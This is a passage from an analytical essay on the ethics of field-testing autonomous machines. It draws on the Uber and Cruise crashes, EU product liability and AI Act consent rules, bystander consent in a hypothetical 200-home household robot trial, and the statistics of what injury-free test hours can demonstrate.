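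The last safeguard was the safety driver, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds straight. According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. The agency named her inattention as the probable cause, and Uber's poor safety culture, Arizona's weak oversight and the pedestrian's crossing as contributing factors. It also noted that people are very bad at watching a machine that seldom fails.

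Uber filmed each driver, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. Even so, they caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rule in the eleven months to February 2018. The company put two people in each car until autumn 2017, then moved to one, partly so that it could put more cars on the road. It had no safety department and no formal safety plan. Arizona did not require a permit or an application from companies that tested with somebody in the car.

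Several of van de Poel's conditions would probably have saved the woman's life if Uber had followed them. Condition 1 would have called for a track test of how the car responded to people crossing away from crosswalks. Uber already had the equipment for this, because it trained its safety drivers on a closed course with motorised dummies that stepped into the road. Condition 4 would have required Uber to keep Volvo's braking or replace it with something equally good. Condition 5 would have required evidence that one driver was enough before Uber removed the second driver to expand its fleet.

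But ordinary safety engineering already called for much the same. Engineers routinely add a second safeguard when they expect the first to fail, and aviation companies have long used formal risk-management systems. In 2015 the engineering association SAE published guidelines on training test drivers, supervising them and moving gradually to harder roads. Uber's changes after the crash were also conventional. It kept Volvo's braking system on, went back to two people per car, installed cameras that sounded a chime when the driver looked away, and limited its tests to 25 miles per hour on a one-mile loop.

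In Arizona, nobody outside Uber could insist on these measures. The NTSB recommended that the state require an application with a plan for managing risk, and have experts review it before granting a permit. Calling the tests an experiment would have helped if it had led to such a review. Without a review, Uber could have agreed to all sixteen conditions and still removed the second person from the car.

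### Cruise's crash in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked hard and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath it, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to seven miles per hour. In its order to Cruise, the California DMV (2023) concluded that this second movement had increased the risk of further injury and might have injured her further.

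Cruise met the DMV the next day. According to the order, the company did not mention that the car had moved again, and the video it showed ended with the first stop. The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October. Cruise told the press that it had shared its material promptly. But a filing by the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) describes a similar omission. It says that in a telephone call on 3 October, a Cruise employee told CPUC staff only that the car had stopped immediately and contacted remote assistance.

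On 24 October 2023, the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing. The *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists misrepresentation of safety information as one of the grounds, and leaves in place the company's permit to test with a safety driver. In effect, the department sent Cruise back to an earlier stage. The car in the crash had been running under the deployment permit, but the DMV suspended the driverless testing permit too because it reasoned that Cruise's test cars might behave in the same way.

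Better containment might have prevented the dragging. Cruise's engineers needed to ask what the car should do when it has hit somebody and can't tell where they are, because pulling over, though usually sensible for a damaged car, could drag them. In 2017 the federal road safety agency had already listed a car's behaviour after a crash among twelve safety topics in its voluntary guidance for developers. A safety driver would probably have known that a person was under the car and kept it still.

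The household robot needs a similar rule. After touching a person, it should stay where it is until a human has looked through its cameras. But if its arm is pressing on someone, the motors should go slack enough for that person to push the arm away.

It is less clear that gradual scaling would have helped. The CPUC's *Resolution TL-19145* (2023) had approved a larger driverless passenger service that August. San Francisco had asked the CPUC to make robotaxi companies meet safety requirements before expanding the service in steps, according to the City Attorney's *City Attorney applauds DMV decision* (2023). A smaller fleet would have been less likely to have this rare accident that autumn. But the software would still have had the fault, and Cruise might have found it only after adding more cars.

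The case also exposes a gap in van de Poel's list. None of his sixteen conditions expressly requires a company to report accidents to the people who can stop the experiment. Cruise's monitoring captured video of the whole event, and the DMV had the power to stop the service, but it did so 22 days after the crash and eleven days after it received the full recording. The Declaration of Helsinki requires researchers to register their studies publicly and publish the results, and van de Poel's comparison of the codes shows no counterpart to either duty among his conditions. For the 200-home trial, the missing rule might require the company to send the complete record of any injury or serious near miss to an outside reviewer within two days. The EU's rules for real-world testing are stricter than van de Poel's conditions on this point, because they already require companies to report serious incidents.

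### Who pays when a trial injures somebody?

Cruise agreed to pay the CPUC $112,500, the largest penalty available (Claims Journal, 2024). This was $7,500 for each of the 15 days the company had withheld information. The penalty was for the concealment and did not compensate the woman under the car, who would have to seek compensation separately.

Under condition 16, harm should be reversible or, if it isn't, somebody should compensate for it. A scald may leave a permanent scar, so in the kettle case meeting the condition would mean providing money and medical care. Hosseini and colleagues add that employers should plan compensation before they introduce a technology, which is good advice for homes as well. Research law does not always guarantee compensation. The Declaration of Helsinki calls for compensation and treatment, but the American Common Rule requires only that researchers tell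 subjects whether any is available, and only when the study involves more than minimal risk. If the trial were classified as research in the United States, subjects might therefore only be told that no compensation is available.

In the EU, the new Product Liability Directive applies to products that enter the market or go into service after 9 December 2026, and a directive from 1985 covers earlier ones. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The new directive treats software as a product. It protects anyone who is hurt, so the neighbour's child could claim even though her parents never signed anything. A manufacturer can't use a clause in a beta-test agreement to avoid liability.

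A manufacturer escapes liability under the directive if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. A prototype that injures a visitor in the company's laboratory would therefore normally fall outside the directive, and the visitor would have to rely on national law, which often requires proof of fault. The 200-home trial is different because, under the directive, a product that has not already been placed on the market goes into service when somebody first uses it in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. Supplying robots to paying households almost certainly counts as placing them on the market or putting them into service. Lending them free of charge to develop a commercial product probably does too, though a university's non-commercial trial might not.

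The company could point out that an approved real-world test does not count as market entry under the AI Act. But that exception applies only for the purposes of the Act, which also leaves companies liable for damage during such tests. The company might instead argue that a robot under test is unfinished. In *Veedfald*, a 2001 case under the old directive, one Danish hospital made a fluid for flushing donor kidneys, and another hospital run by the same county authority used it. The EU's Court of Justice held that the fluid was in circulation, although it had never left the authority's control. The court accepted that the exemption could cover an unfinished product that somebody used against the producer's wishes, but the robot company wants the families to use its robot. No court has yet applied the new directive to a field trial, so some doubt remains.

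A different defence could matter more for experimental technology. A manufacturer is not liable if scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, although countries may exclude this defence in some circumstances. The test is what anyone could have discovered, so a company that had never tried its robot near a kettle could not rely on its own ignorance. But if the harm was undiscoverable, the injured family could bear the losses from the kind of risk that makes the technology experimental.

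The company can close that gap itself by promising, before the first robot arrives, to pay for any injury the robot causes, including injuries to visitors and unforeseeable ones. Before manufacturers test self-driving cars on public roads in California, the state already requires them to show that they can pay damages. An insurer could provide similar cover for the 200-home trial and pay medical bills immediately. The company and the insurer could argue later about whether the arm, the software or the remote operator caused the injury.

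## Who must consent to a field trial, and can they?

A promise to pay for injuries helps the neighbour's child only after she is hurt, and it gives her parents no say over whether she goes near the robot. In research ethics, people usually get that say through informed consent, which is voluntary agreement by someone who understands what taking part involves. In the 200-home trial, one person in each home has signed a contract, but many more people will share a room with the robot.

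### The people around the robot

| Person | What the company can tell them | What they can accept | What refusing costs them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | All it knows about the robot, and what it does not know | Risk to themselves and recordings of themselves | The robot, and perhaps a fee they have already paid |
| Other household members | The same, if it asks to speak to them | The same, though a parent decides for a young child | The use of some rooms at home, or a quarrel |
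| Adult visitors | A few sentences at the door, usually through the host | Being near the robot for an evening | The visit |
| Visiting children | Very little | Nothing without a parent | The visit |
| Workers in the home | As much as it tells the buyer | Risk and recordings, if they are free to refuse | A shift, or the job |
| Passers-by | Whatever fits on a label | A brief encounter | A detour |

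Even the buyer can't find out how often the robot will spill something hot, because nobody knows yet. People can knowingly accept an unknown risk, as patients do when they join the first trial of a new drug. But the company has to tell them the risk is unknown, which is awkward when it is also trying to sell them the robot.

The buyer cannot consent for the other adults in the home. A partner who dislikes the cameras may put up with them to avoid an argument, and a lodger may first hear of the trial when the robot arrives. A grandparent with dementia might agree in the morning and be frightened of the robot by the afternoon.

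The neighbour's parents have presumably trusted the host with small decisions, such as what their daughter eats, but letting her take part in a robot trial goes well beyond that. A cleaner or home carer comes every week, so the company could explain the trial to her properly, but she may not feel able to say no to the person who pays her. If the robot takes out the rubbish, the trial may also involve passers-by in the corridor or on the pavement.

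Most of these people will say neither yes nor no. Sarathy, Arnold and Scheutz (2019), in *When Exceptions are the Norm*, take several kinds of consent from American tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as unwanted touching, and apply them to robots. Actual consent is a person's real willingness, whether or not she says so. Apparent consent exists when someone reasonably but wrongly believes the other person is willing. Presumed consent covers acts a person would have accepted if there had been time to ask, such as pushing a child out of the way of a car. They also discuss reluctant consent, as when a taxi passenger says nothing while the driver takes a route that brings back a painful memory.

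A guest who sees the robot and sits down anyway has perhaps given apparent consent to its moving around him. If the robot pulled a toddler away from a hot kettle, the company could probably rely on presumed consent. But in both cases the consent is to a particular act, and it would be hard to justify treating a guest's silence as permission to use film of him to develop a product.

### Home robots with remote operators

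The Norwegian-American company 1X is selling a humanoid household robot called NEO. Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, reported in July that it was due in American homes late in the year. Customers could pay a $200 deposit, then buy the robot for $20,000 or subscribe for $499 a month. Human operators would steer NEO at first because it could not yet work entirely on its own, and Mielnik noted doubts about customers' privacy. In October, Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) described the robot as already on sale but controlled by an operator wearing a virtual-reality headset. NEO's hands can sense touch and control their force, but Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, concluded that the robot still needed reliable autonomy before it could handle everyday chores.

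A buyer who knows about the operator can consent to being watched. In October 2025 the company's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, told the *Wall Street Journal* that operators would connect only with the owner's approval, and that owners could close off rooms and have the software blur people in the operator's view. These protections are useful, but the owner controls all of them. A guest who doesn't want to be watched has to know that there is an operator and then ask the host to use them.

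Blurring also helps with privacy more than with safety. An operator could probably still see a blurred child as a moving shape, but might not notice that she was reaching for a kettle.

In Sunday's home trial of its robot Memo, strangers watched live much less, because the robot rarely had a remote operator. The families had volunteered, but that did not mean any guests had agreed to take part. A company that deals only with its customers relies on them to tell everyone else about the robot.

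### Coupling

Refusing is hard for most of these people because the trial takes place somewhere they already go. Mollen and the philosopher Michael Klenk call this coupling, where two options that used to be separate can now only be chosen or rejected together.

Their example is Stratumseind, a nightlife street in the Dutch city of Eindhoven. After a laboratory study, researchers spent two years testing whether coloured light panels there made people less aggressive. Before the test, going to the street and volunteering for a lighting study were separate choices. During the test, anyone who went to the street became a research subject, so someone who wanted to visit her usual bar could no longer do so without taking part in an experiment.

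Telling her about the test would not have restored that option. A sign at the end of the street would have let her choose to stay away, but she would then have lost her evening out. Coupling is therefore a different problem from missing consent, and it can remain after everyone has agreed. Mollen and Klenk consider it more serious when the ordinary activity matters more to the person, when the test is riskier, and when the person has less control over whether the activity is tied to the test.

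The same could be said of a toll road, which people can use only if they pay, and few people think toll roads wrong anyone. Mollen and Klenk reply that drivers know about the toll, whereas many research subjects don't know about the research. They add that if a road has always charged a toll, nobody ever had the option of using it for free. They accept that turning a free road into a toll road does take an option away and may raise the same ethical questions as a field trial.

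That concession makes coupling a very broad idea. A café that starts playing music has also tied coffee to something its customers didn't ask for. So coupling alone can't show that a trial is wrong, but it draws attention to what people could do before the trial began.

In the 200-home trial, the buyer is like a driver on a road that has always had a toll, because she could never have had this robot without joining the trial. Her partner and the child next door are more like the visitor to Stratumseind. Before the robot arrived, he could make tea in his own kitchen and the child could visit without taking part in a trial.

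Withdrawing from a trial is much harder when the home itself is being tested. At Delft University of Technology, people live in experimental houses called DreamHûs, where researchers test heating, insulation and smart-home equipment. The residents signed up for this, but anyone who no longer wants to be a subject has to move out. A trial of a household robot is easier to leave, because someone can switch the robot off or shut it in a cupboard. Mollen and Klenk make a similar point about airports, where a traveller may be able to avoid an experimental biometric gate by using another one.

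### The identification problem

A company can't get everyone's consent to a field trial unless it knows who will be affected. Martin and Schinzinger, who described engineering as social experimentation, recognised this problem. Mollen calls it the identification problem and argues that it affects much more of research ethics than consent. Researchers who can't identify their subjects can't remove a person's data on request, check whether they selected subjects fairly, or pay compensation. After French nuclear tests in the Algerian Sahara, nomads collected contaminated scrap metal and melted it down to make jewellery and kitchen utensils. By the time France offered compensation in 2010, many of those affected had died or were hard to identify.

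It isn't always clear who counts as a subject. A neighbour who hears the robot through the wall is affected by the trial in some way, but it isn't obvious that she is a subject. There is also the practical problem of identifying everyone who might be involved, which depends on how much control the researchers have over who comes near. Amazon could in principle have named everyone who might meet Digit, a robot it tested in its warehouses, because only staff could enter. The Dutch police could not have done this when they gave body cameras to 100 officers, because the officers could meet anyone.

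A home is somewhere in between. Visitors come and go unpredictably, but nearly all use the front door and somebody usually lets them in. The company could ask the buyer to identify regular visitors, speak to them before delivery, and have the host park the robot when anyone else arrives. But it should not keep a list of every visitor, because the ethics procedure would then create a new privacy problem by telling the company who visits whom.

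The political scientists Rose McDermott and Peter Hatemi, whom Mollen quotes, reject the excuse that asking so many people for consent is impractical. They argue that anyone who can manipulate millions of people can also ask for their consent, and that governments already reach the public through phone alerts, billboards and television. This is a fair answer to a social media company, which can put a question on every user's screen. It is less helpful for a delivery robot, because a billboard can tell pedestrians about a trial but can't record which of them said no.

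### Risks from people with unchecked power

The neighbour's child may have grounds for complaint even though nobody was hurt when the kettle fell. Mollen reports an argument by the philosophers Maheshwari and Nyholm about experimental self-driving cars in residential areas. They argue that something is wrong when one party has "uncontrolled or unchecked power to impose risk" on others who are vulnerable to it. They call this a dominating risk imposition.

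In the 200-home trial, the company could double the speed of the robot's arm overnight. The child would face a greater danger the next afternoon, and neither she nor her parents could have prevented the change or known about it. On this view, the relationship is objectionable even if the company never changes the speed.

Product-safety law and the duty to pay damages if someone gets hurt do limit the company's power, but they mostly operate after an accident and depend on somebody finding out what the company did. A reviewer who could refuse the software update would be a stronger check.

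The argument resembles a republican tradition in political philosophy, which holds that people are unfree when someone else can interfere with them arbitrarily. Writers in that tradition accept that power can stop being arbitrary if effective rules control it, or if the people it affects control it together. A street trial can therefore meet the objection without asking every pedestrian for permission.

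### Consent in studies of robots in public

Researchers who take robots into public places have had to deal with these problems. Liang, Babel and colleagues (2026) write in *A Checklist for Deploying Robots in Public* that encounters in such places are largely unrestricted and that there is no standard practice for these trials.

In autumn 2022 a team placed two wheeled trash barrels in Astor Place, a plaza in Manhattan, for up to two hours a day over two weeks. The barrels seemed to move by themselves, but two researchers steered them from the edge of the seating area. Each barrel carried a camera that recorded sound and video in every direction. Two more cameras, high on the wall of a coffee shop, went mostly unnoticed.

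*Making Sense of Robots in Public Spaces* (Bu, Fischer and Ju, 2025) reports that an ethics board waived parts of informed consent under the Common Rule's conditions for minimal-risk research. After people interacted with a robot barrel, an interviewer asked for permission to use the footage and recorded their spoken answer. The team did not want signatures because a signed form would have been the only record linking a person to the study, and a leak of that link was the main risk. It did not seek permission from people who had only walked past, because it considered such contact trivial. The team acknowledged that hiding the operators could count as deception.

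The team also put up no notices, because posters might have kept some people away from the plaza and attracted others who came only to see the robots (Bu, Bremers and colleagues, 2024, *Field Notes on Deploying Research Robots in Public Spaces*). If bystanders started talking to a hidden operator, the operator was not allowed to lie about the robots, because that would have made the work a deception study. After consulting the university's ethics office, the team decided that operators would say the robots were part of a university study.

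These are good reasons for a slow barrel in a roomy plaza. But asking for consent afterwards can only settle what happens to the recording, because the barrel has already approached the person. The claim that contact was trivial also depended on the place. When the team temporarily moved the barrels to a traffic island near a subway entrance and several pharmacies, people complained that the robots put them at risk. Someone leaning on a walking stick might not have found the encounter trivial in either place.

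In *Peek into the 'White-Box'*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) drove a small white robot up to a puddle full of leaves at the University of Sydney, made it look stuck, and waited to see who would help. They ran this test for 15.5 hours at three places on campus, with approval from the university's ethics committee. They asked people for verbal consent to an interview after those people had engaged with the robot or stopped to look at it. They did not ask for consent from passers-by whom their camera had filmed incidentally, but blurred anything that could identify them.

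The paper's traffic counts suggest that people walked past the robot roughly 13,000 times, although many probably passed more than once. The researchers conducted 45 interviews. They could not realistically have asked everyone for consent beforehand, and blurring was a sensible way to protect the people they couldn't ask.

Some of the people who did help the robot acted partly on a false belief, though the harm was tiny. Four said they helped partly because they thought they were teaching the robot's algorithm, but a researcher was driving it with a gamepad. Interviewers did not explain this, though they handed out a printed statement with more details about the study. The robot also carried a sign that read "on delivery" so that nobody would take it for a research prototype.

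*Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (Memmesheimer, Overbeck and colleagues, 2026) describes how an expert panel assessed two cleaning robots and a library assistant robot in Germany over three years, in settings that ranged from controlled conditions to public operation. According to the paper's ethics statement, the work needed neither approval nor written consent, because the panel was measuring robots, collected no personal data and had no human research subjects.

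The reasoning fits the usual definition of a subject as a person about whom researchers gather information. Being near a machine that could hurt you doesn't make you a subject. In collision tests with measuring devices, the panel found that one robot hit too hard when a person drove it remotely, because it went faster than in its autonomous mode. It also noted that existing test objects imitate adults' legs but not children or walking aids. These findings matter a great deal to bystanders, and the panel was right to look for them, but the work had no research subjects.

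The household robot company could make the same argument if its logs contain only the arm's position and whether each task succeeded, because it would be collecting data only about the robot. The child beside the kettle would then have no protection as a research subject, even if she was close enough to be scalded.

### Consent under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires informed consent for testing high-risk systems in real-world conditions. Article 61 lists what the company must tell people, including the test's aims, expected length and any inconvenience, their right to refuse or leave, and how to ask for the system's decisions to be reversed or disregarded. People must consent before they take part, and the company must date and document the consent and give them a copy. The New York method of recording a yes after the encounter would not meet these requirements.

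Under Article 60, subjects can withdraw without giving a reason or suffering any detriment. If a household has paid for 30 days and leaves on the twelfth, the company should probably refund the rest, since losing the money looks like a detriment. A legal representative may withdraw on a subject's behalf, which matters for children. But withdrawal does not affect what the company has already done. This suggests that the company need not retrain a model that has learned from a subject's data, even if it has to delete the data.

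All these rights belong to a "subject", which Article 3(58) defines as a natural person "who participates in testing in real-world conditions". The households in the trial clearly participate, but the neighbour's child might not. If she doesn't, she also falls outside the condition in Article 60 that protects subjects who are vulnerable because of their age.

Article 60's exception for law enforcement supports a wider reading of the definition. It allows a trial without consent if asking for consent would prevent the test, provided that the test has no negative effect on the subjects and their personal data is deleted afterwards. People count as subjects under this exception even though nobody has asked them, so "participates" can't simply mean "has agreed to take part".

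But if everyone near a robot counted as a subject, a company could hardly ever test a high-risk delivery robot in a street, because it would have to give each pedestrian a dated document in advance. Lawmakers may have intended that result, since they made an exception for the police and not for delivery companies, but it seems unlikely in an article meant to make field trials possible.

A middle reading would count people as subjects if the trial uses their behaviour or data. The child would be a subject if the company was studying how its robot behaves around children, and the cleaner would be one if the robot learned from watching her. This is probably the most natural reading, but like every rule based on information, it lets the company owe people less by recording less about them.

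The Commission could fill part of the gap without changing the definition. It must specify the detailed contents of a testing plan, and it could require companies to state in every plan who else will be near the system and how they will protect those people. The rules that extend consent to robots under Article 60a leave much to national frameworks, which could include the same requirement.

### Does consent give everyone a veto?

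If everyone exposed to a trial must agree, any one of them can stop it. Suppose 1,000 people use a street, and 99% of people would accept a delivery robot there. If they decide independently, the chance that all 1,000 accept is about one in 23,000. One person with a grudge against the company could block a trial that everyone else wanted, including a disabled neighbour who can't carry her own shopping.

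The objection is much weaker inside a home. With the same rate of acceptance, a household of four and its ten regular visitors would all consent about 87% of the time. If one of them refused, the trial would end in that home but continue in the other 199. A refusal can still be hard on someone, for instance if a lodger says no and a disabled tenant loses a robot she needs, but people who share a home already have to settle disputes like this.

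So the company should ask every adult who lives in the home and anyone who regularly works there. For people it can't ask, something else has to replace individual consent, as already happens with learner drivers. Nobody asks pedestrians whether they accept the risk, but legislatures have set conditions for learners, such as supervision by an experienced driver, and many countries require a plate on the car to warn others.

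### Substitutes for individual consent

Van de Poel's conditions 10 to 15 rely on several such substitutes. Condition 10 requires only that people be informed. The interviews in New York suggest what they would want to know. Few people asked how the barrels worked, but many asked about the camera, including whether it was recording and who could see the video. Bu and colleagues suggest putting icons on robots to show what happens to footage. A card on the front door could tell visitors that a robot is on trial, that a remote operator may be watching, and that the host will park it if they ask.

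The researchers in New York avoided notices because they wanted people to behave naturally. A company selling household robots has less reason to avoid them, since people will also know about the robot after its release. The bigger limitation is that a notice only helps people who can read it and act on it.

Condition 11 is that democratically legitimate bodies approve the experiment. For street trials, that could be a city council or a state agency, but the two may disagree, as they did over San Francisco's robotaxis in 2023. The New York team had written permission from the business improvement district that managed the plaza. Property owners largely run such districts, so its permission was more like a landlord's consent than a democratic decision. For home trials, a legislature could set general rules and leave an independent committee to apply them, since a council vote on 200 private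 kitchens would be excessive.

Condition 12 gives subjects some influence over the experiment. Early advice can change a design considerably. The New York team first proposed robotic chairs but settled on trash barrels in discussions with the plaza's owners, partly because moving chairs might have been a hazard. Consulting the public is harder, because people with objections are less likely to take part. Bu and colleagues report that people who agreed to an interview usually liked the robots, while those who disliked them tended to leave or refuse. A home trial that relies on feedback from buyers has the same bias, so the company should also speak to partners and cleaners without the buyer in the room.

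Condition 13, the right to withdraw, depends here on how easily people can avoid the robot. A household could keep one bathroom and one bedroom permanently free of it, and stop it whenever a visitor asks. In a street trial, the robot could keep to one pavement so that people can use the other. These measures remove some of the coupling, but the company then learns less about how its robot behaves around people. If the robot is always put away when children visit, the trial can't show that it is safe around them.

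Condition 14 concerns vulnerable people. This trial shouldn't exclude all of them, because an older customer who can't lift a laundry basket may gain more from the robot than anyone else. It would be better to give her extra protection, such as letting a relative stop the trial too and visiting her each week instead of telephoning. If she can no longer understand the trial, a representative's signature shouldn't be enough to keep the robot running when she is plainly frightened of it.

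Condition 15 concerns who gets the benefits and who faces the hazards. A buyer who can spend $20,000 on a robot gets clean laundry, while the cleaner has to work beside an arm that may knock over a kettle, and she could eventually lose working hours to the robot. Her consent would mean more if the company paid her for the time spent explaining the trial to her, and if the household agreed beforehand that she could have the robot switched off during her shifts without losing pay.

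## How much evidence can a field trial give for a release?

After the 30-day trial, the company has to decide whether to release the robot, and it will want to use the trial as evidence. Suppose the 200 robots run for 24,000 hours in total without injuring anyone. The company could truthfully advertise 24,000 injury-free hours in real homes, but this record is much weaker evidence of safety than most buyers would think.

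### The rule of three

If the robot has the same small chance, p, of injuring somebody in every hour of work, and what happens in one hour doesn't affect the next, then its chance of working n hours without an injury is (1 − p)^n. By convention, statisticians call a clean record surprising if it had less than a 5% chance of happening. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives the largest p for which a clean record wouldn't be surprising, which is about 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 3/n after n independent trials without a failure.

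For the 200-home trial, the bound is 3/24,000, or one injury per 8,000 hours. At that rate, a million robots used four hours a day would work four million hours and injure 500 people every day, even though each household would average less than one injury every five years.

The true rate could be far lower, or even zero, but nobody could tell from the trial's record alone whether the robot was harmless or would hurt 500 people a day.

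The kettle spill on the twelfth day hurt nobody, so it doesn't count as an injury. But for spills of boiling water, the trial now has one event instead of none, which raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7. The trial therefore does not rule out a rate of one such spill per 5,000 hours. At that rate, a million robots would cause nearly 800 a day.

The same arithmetic applies to reliability. The 121 laundry-folding tasks that Sunday's robot Memo completed without a hardware failure are compatible with a failure rate of one in 40. To show that a robot succeeds 99.9% of the time, a company would need about 3,000 tasks in a row without a failure, and 30,000 for 99.99%. Each extra nine of reliability therefore takes ten times as much testing to demonstrate, and Brooks expects each to take another decade of engineering.

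### The same calculation for self-driving cars

California requires 50,000 miles of testing before a manufacturer can apply to move an ordinary self-driving car to the next permit stage. If a car covers that distance without an injury crash, the 95% upper bound on its injury crash rate is about one per 16,700 miles. Waymo, the robotaxi company, estimates that human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles on the streets where its cars operate. The test car's rate could therefore still be about sixteen times that of a human driver. An average human driver would have about an 83% chance of covering the same distance without an injury crash, so a clean record at this stage is weak evidence that the car is safe.

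A 50,000-mile trial gives almost no evidence about the death rate. According to NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, 36,640 people died on American roads in 2025, or 1.10 per 100 million miles. Driving 50,000 miles without a death rules out only rates above 6,000 per 100 million miles, more than 5,000 times the national rate.

Potter's *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* gives a newer, lower rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026. But the rate tends to be lower early in the year. In 2015, for example, it was 1.03 in the first quarter, 1.08 in the second and 1.15 for the full year, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025*. The full-year figure for 2025 is therefore the better benchmark.

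A fleet would have to drive about 273 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no worse than the national average of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated 275 million miles in 2016, when the death rate was slightly lower. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would have needed twelve and a half years to drive that far. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test driving alone before selling them.

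Waymo's cars have since driven the distance that looked out of reach in 2016, although not before release. They had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026 and were adding millions more every week, so they probably passed 275 million in July.

This milestone isn't enough to draw a conclusion about deaths. The figure of 275 million miles applies only if nobody dies, and a single death, even one caused by another driver, would raise it to about 430 million. Waymo doesn't publish fatal crashes as a separate category, and acknowledges that it has too few miles for a statistically significant result. The national rate is also a rough comparison for cars that drive mostly on city streets, because it includes motorways and country roads.

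### Waymo's crash record

There is much more evidence about less severe crashes. Waymo compares its driverless cars with human drivers in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco area, and counts crashes regardless of who caused them.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
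| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The last row amounts to about three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Three is a small number, but even the upper end of its 95% confidence interval is about nine.

Waymo takes data on its own crashes from reports that federal rules require, and data on human drivers' crashes from police records. People report only about two-thirds of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human figure in the first row. It leaves the other two rows unadjusted, which if anything favours the human drivers. It also gives more weight to human crashes in the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It counts crashed vehicles for both Waymo and human drivers, because the average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles. Comparing human crashes per mile with crashed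 Waymo cars per mile would make Waymo look almost twice as bad as it is.

The comparison leaves out motorways, and none of these cities gets much snow. It also combines results from every software version Waymo has used. Waymo's cars can request help from a remote worker in unusual situations, so the record reflects the performance of both the cars and those workers.

Waymo has an interest in the result, but outsiders have reached a similar one. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the reports on 736 crashes involving several companies' automated vehicles. They judged that a reasonable person would, or might, have reported only 22% of the crashes to the police. Their employer, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), published the main results in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Over about 50 million driverless miles up to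 the end of 2024, Waymo had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers in the same areas, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The reduction in all such crashes was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where there was little data, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

Judging what a reasonable person would report is subjective, though two of the three researchers had to agree. The researchers also found no fatal crashes in the federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024. By the rule of three, with no deaths in 50 million miles, the death rate could still be as high as six per 100 million miles, more than five times the national rate.

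Together, these results are good evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do on the streets where they operate. But almost all of this evidence came after the company opened its service. In 2020, the year Waymo began offering driverless rides to the public in Phoenix, its cars drove only 74,000 miles there without a human driver, according to figures that Teoh and colleagues cite. In 2024 they drove 20.9 million. Waymo therefore had to base its decision to release the cars on something other than a driverless crash rate.

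### Updates and remote operators

The rule of three also assumes that the company tested one unchanging robot, working alone, in typical homes. Few field trials meet these conditions.

If the engineer corrects the arm's movement on the twelfth night, the first 9,600 hours come from a version that the company will not sell. The other 14,400 hours are too few to rule out a rate of one injury per 4,800 hours for the corrected robot. The company could freeze the software for the whole trial, but it would then have to stop kitchen work or leave a known hazard in people's homes. It could instead restart the count after each update, but each restart would require another month of testing.

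Waymo combines the miles driven by its different software versions because splitting them would leave too few for firm conclusions about any one version. This is reasonable for judging the service as a whole, but it gives weaker evidence that a recent update is safe, since one bad version would barely change an average over 271 million miles.

The number of updates matters too. Suppose the company sends four during the trial and none causes trouble. By the same 95% standard, more than half of its future updates could still be dangerous. A fixed set of tests that every new version must pass before it reaches a home would help, but it would mostly catch faults that somebody had already thought of.

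A remote operator can hide a robot's failures. Suppose she takes over 240 times in the 200-home trial, and in twelve of those cases the robot would otherwise have hurt someone. The trial would record no injuries, although without her the robot would have caused one every 2,000 hours. To find this out, the company would have to replay each takeover in a simulation or with a dummy. This takes time, and the result depends on how well the simulation imitates a toddler.

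Counting takeovers can mislead in the other direction, because a cautious operator steps in more often. The California DMV used to make companies report every time a test driver switched off the automation. It dropped the requirement because the reports gave little useful information about safety, and now asks about takeovers that follow a failure of the driving system.

The company could also keep the operators after release and claim only that the robot and operator are safe together. This would be honest but expensive, because with one operator for every four robots, a million robots working at once would need 250,000 operators.

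### Who gets a robot in the trial

The location of a trial can affect its results as much as the quality of the robot. In Waymo's data, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. A self-driving car that matched the human average in each city would look more than three times as safe in Phoenix as in San Francisco.

Homes probably differ even more than cities. If only 20 of the 200 homes have a toddler, the company has 2,400 hours of evidence about toddlers, and an injury rate of one per 800 hours in such homes remains possible. It could choose homes at random from its likely customers and add extra homes with small children, but then it would have to persuade reluctant families and expose more children to an unproven robot. Otherwise, it can release the robot only to homes like those in the trial and lose the other customers.

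A trial gives stronger evidence when its hours are spread over many homes. Twenty robots working for 300 days would also produce 24,000 hours. But suppose some homes contain something the robot is bound to hit within a month, such as a glass table its cameras can't see. After a clean trial in 20 homes, as many as 14% of all homes could still contain such an object, compared with 1.5% after a clean trial in 200.

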